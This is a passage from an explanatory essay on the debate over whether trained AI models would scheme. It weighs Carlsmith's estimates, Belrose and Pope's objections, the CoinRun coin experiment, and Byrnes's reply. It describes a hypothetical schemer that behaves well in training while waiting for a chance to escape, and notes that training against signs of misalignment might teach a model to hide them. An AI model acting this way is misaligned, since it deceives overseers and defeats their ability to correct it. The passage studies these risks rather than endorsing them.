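or a millionth of the model. A schemer would not save even this much, because it also has to understand honesty and reward to do well in training. The saving can come only from using one concept rather than another as the goal. If the model knew 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the most a schemer could save on an average concept is 50 parameters.

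Scheming also takes extra computation, because the model has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and watch for a chance to stop. Carlsmith supposes that working this out takes 10 of the 10,000 consecutive steps available for an answer, or 0.1 per cent of the computation. He guesses that this matters more than saving a millionth of the parameters. He admits that the comparison is rough. Parameters and computing steps have no common unit, and a model with a memory might not need to repeat the reasoning.

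Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25 per cent. Yet both sides reject the strict counting argument and think some training pressures work against schemers. Nobody has measured the pressures for and against scheming in a large model, and much of the gap comes from how seriously each side takes the hazy counting argument without such measurements.

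### The coin experiment as evidence

Researchers who disagree about the goals of advanced AI have cited the CoinRun experiment, in which the agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites it to show that a correct reward is not enough to make an agent learn the intended goal. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, but it still learned a different goal.

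Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025, expect systems trained by methods like today's to develop preferences very unlike human ones. On their website, they argue that this is because there are many ways to perform well in training, which is also the first step in Cotra's argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, objects that their thesis is not based on evidence. The experiments with ambiguous data do support the claim that there are many ways to perform well, but whether training would produce alien preferences depends on what it favours.

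A later reviewer of the essay by Belrose and Pope used the coin experiment against the website's explanation. Moving the coin in a few training levels had largely fixed the problem, even though a vast number of strange policies would also have fitted those levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level. Training evidently favoured the intended goal over the strange alternatives once running to the end no longer fitted the data.

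Byrnes answered that these agents could not scheme. Counterexamples correct a network only if it gets them wrong. A schemer that knows which answer its trainers want will give that answer whatever its goal, so counterexamples don't change the goal. Byrnes accepted that counting arguments are weak if this kind of scheming is unrealistic, and he was unsure whether such scheming was a good way to think about the leading language models of the time.

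A model that schemes may give the same answers in training as a model that has the goals people intended. Shah, Varma and colleagues therefore suggest also examining a model's internal computation for signs that it knows its behaviour is not what people intended. They add that training against such signs might produce a model that hides them.
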